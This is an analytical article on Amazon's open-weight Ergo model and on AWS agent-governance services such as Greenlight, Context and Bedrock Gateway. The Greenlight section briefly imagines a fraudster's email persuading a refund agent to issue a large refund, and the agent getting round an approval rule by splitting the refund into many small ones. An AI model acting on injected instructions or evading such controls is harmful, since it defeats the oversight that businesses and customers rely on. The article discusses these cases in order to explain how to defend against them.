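A software company with 200 programmers could download Ergo on the day of its release and pay Amazon nothing. Amazon could still earn more as a result in several ways, though the evidence for them varies a lot.

A business customer might first test Ergo on its own server, then move to Bedrock when it sees what the server costs. Bedrock would probably be cheaper, as an early test by ComputingForGeeks suggests. Amazon's licence also makes it harder for large rival clouds to offer the same service. But nobody has shown that downloads lead to Bedrock sales. Free weights may help because engineers can try the model without asking for a budget and managers know they could leave AWS later, but both ideas are guesses about how buyers behave.

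Once the company's agents are running on Bedrock, they need other services from AWS. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, needs somewhere to store the code and a computer to run tests. Jassy told investors that customers who run inference near their data go on to buy more computing, storage and networking. This is the seller's own claim, and Amazon hasn't published how much extra a typical Bedrock customer spends. But it is plausible, because running tests takes computing power whichever model wrote the code. Amazon also earns money if the company runs Ergo itself on a server rented from AWS.

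Every Bedrock customer who uses Ergo is using Trainium3 chips. Jassy says that owning the chip gives AWS a cost advantage, so Amazon may keep more of each dollar these customers spend than it would with Nvidia's hardware. But customers had already reserved nearly all of Trainium3 by the spring. In the short run, AWS can't rent the chips that serve Ergo to anyone else, so Ergo would raise Amazon's income only if it earned more per chip than renting them out would.

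Ergo makes more sense as a way to fill the capacity that Amazon will build in 2027 and later. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to spend at least $210 billion with AWS. Not all of that is for Trainium, since Amazon says Anthropic's commitment also covers tens of millions of Graviton cores. Even so, Amazon depends heavily on two customers that could later prefer another supplier's chips. If thousands of smaller businesses used Ergo, Amazon would depend less on those two. No Amazon executive has given this as a reason for releasing the model, so it remains an inference.

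Bargaining power as a motive is also an inference. Suppose Amazon's own staff use $1 billion of Claude a year, an invented figure. If Ergo could take over 40% of that work at a quarter of the price, Amazon would save $300 million. It could then ask for a better price on the remaining $600 million, and a 10% discount would save another $60 million. In this example, moving work to Ergo saves five times as much as the discount, and Amazon could do that without publishing the weights. The free release adds to Amazon's savings only if it also gives other customers a credible alternative to Claude and their bargaining lowers prices generally. Lower prices would help Amazon as a buyer of Claude, but not as a shareholder in Anthropic.

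Of the steps that could lead from a free download of Ergo to AWS income, the middle one has the most support, since customers on Bedrock already pay for computing. The first step has the least because it is too early to see what people do after downloading Ergo.

### Greenlight

Garman spent much of his keynote on a different obstacle to AWS's growth, which is that businesses don't trust agents to work unsupervised. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The calculation multiplies the chance of success at each step:

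0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

With an error rate of 0.01%, the agent would succeed about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that a single error ruins the job and that errors are independent. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, especially in code that has automatic tests. But an agent can't take back a payment as easily as it can rewrite a line of code, so Garman's example is more realistic for work that involves moving money.

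AWS Greenlight is meant to stop the most harmful of these errors. A company writes its rules in ordinary language, and the service turns them into precise logical conditions. When an agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment system, Greenlight checks the request against those conditions and blocks it if it violates any of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The limit therefore doesn't depend on whether the model remembers or obeys its instructions.

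For example, a shop that lets an agent issue refunds could require a person to approve any refund over $200. Greenlight would then block the agent from issuing a $5,000 refund without approval, even if a fraudster's email had persuaded it to.

The agent could get around the rule by sending 25 refunds of $200 instead. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also checks the rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which means methods that prove a statement for every possible case instead of testing a sample.

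The proof covers only the rules the company wrote. If the agent tries to send $50 to the wrong customer and no rule forbids it, the payment goes through. Someone still has to think of the right rules, and Garman told AWS's partners that customers would need their help with this.

### Context and Bedrock Gateway

AWS Context addresses mistakes that agents make because they lack knowledge of the business. Amazon says it connects to a company's data where it is stored and maps what the data means. For example, a manager might ask an agent how many active customers the company lost last month. The sales team may count anyone who has signed a contract as active, while the accounts team counts only those who have paid in the past 90 days. An agent that picks the wrong definition will report the wrong number. With Context, every agent should start from the same definition, whichever model it runs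 on.

*AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes Bedrock Gateway as the part of AWS's plan that provides financial control. An agent that fails a test on Friday evening might retry the same repair all weekend. At 56 cents per attempt, 5,000 attempts would cost $2,800, but a $100 spending limit would stop the agent after 178. Ergo's low prices make each attempt cheaper, but they also make it easier to let agents run without watching them.

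### Quick and Kiro

AWS Quick is an assistant for office workers. It works across email, calendars, files and other companies' products, including Slack and Salesforce. After a sales call, for example, it could draft the follow-up email, update the customer's record and arrange the next meeting. Amazon says Quick follows a company's existing access rules, so an employee who can't open the payroll files shouldn't be able to reach them by asking Quick. At re:Invent, AWS added productivity tools and features for particular industries.

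Kiro does the same kind of job for programmers. It is "spec-driven", meaning it works from a written specification. A developer who wants a password-reset feature would first use Kiro to settle details such as how long a reset link stays valid, and Kiro would then write the code. Amazon promotes Ergo for this kind of work.

Kiro also gives Amazon a ready-made group of users for Ergo. Amazon says Kiro's usage tripled in the second quarter of 2026, but that was months before Ergo came out, so Kiro was running on other models. If Kiro's users now give routine tasks to Ergo, Amazon can handle those tasks with its own model and chips. It is too early to know how many will. Programmers care a great deal about failed attempts, and the newest Claude models fail much less often than Ergo on Amazon's own coding tests.

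### Did managing agents matter more than Ergo?

Hinchcliffe writes that Ergo "supplied the attention-grabbing reveal", but that the more important idea was to surround any model with rules, business knowledge and spending controls. In his reading, AWS is trying to make up for its weakness in models by being strong in the parts that businesses must get right. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, also describes security and governance as central to Garman's plans for agents.

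Amazon's business gives some support to this view. Amazon could earn money from Greenlight and Context even if a customer uses only Claude, but it earns money from Ergo only when someone chooses that model. Jassy said that users of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. In July, Amazon announced that it would spend $1 billion on a team of engineers who work inside customers' companies to build agents, but it hasn't said what Ergo cost.

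Much of this is still a plan, though. Greenlight was still in preview in December, and Hinchcliffe warns that some of the launches are less mature than others. EconoTimes' *AWS Assembles Pieces of Enterprise AI Stack Around Context, Controls and Compute* (2026) points out that businesses don't yet know whether these services reduce the cost of preparing data and supervising agents. Writing good rules takes staff time, and a badly written rule could block useful work.

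Amazon also treated the model as a priority. It moved resources away from most of Nova to build a new flagship, and put Ergo first in its own list of news from the conference.

The two efforts also depend on each other more than Hinchcliffe's ranking suggests. Few businesses would have an agent take 1,000 steps on a minor task if they had to pay premium prices or couldn't limit what the agent can do. The two efforts differ most in how easily a customer can leave. A company that leaves AWS can take its copy of Ergo to another cloud, but it would probably have to rebuild its Greenlight rules and Context definitions, which could take months. These services may therefore do more than the model to keep customers on AWS.
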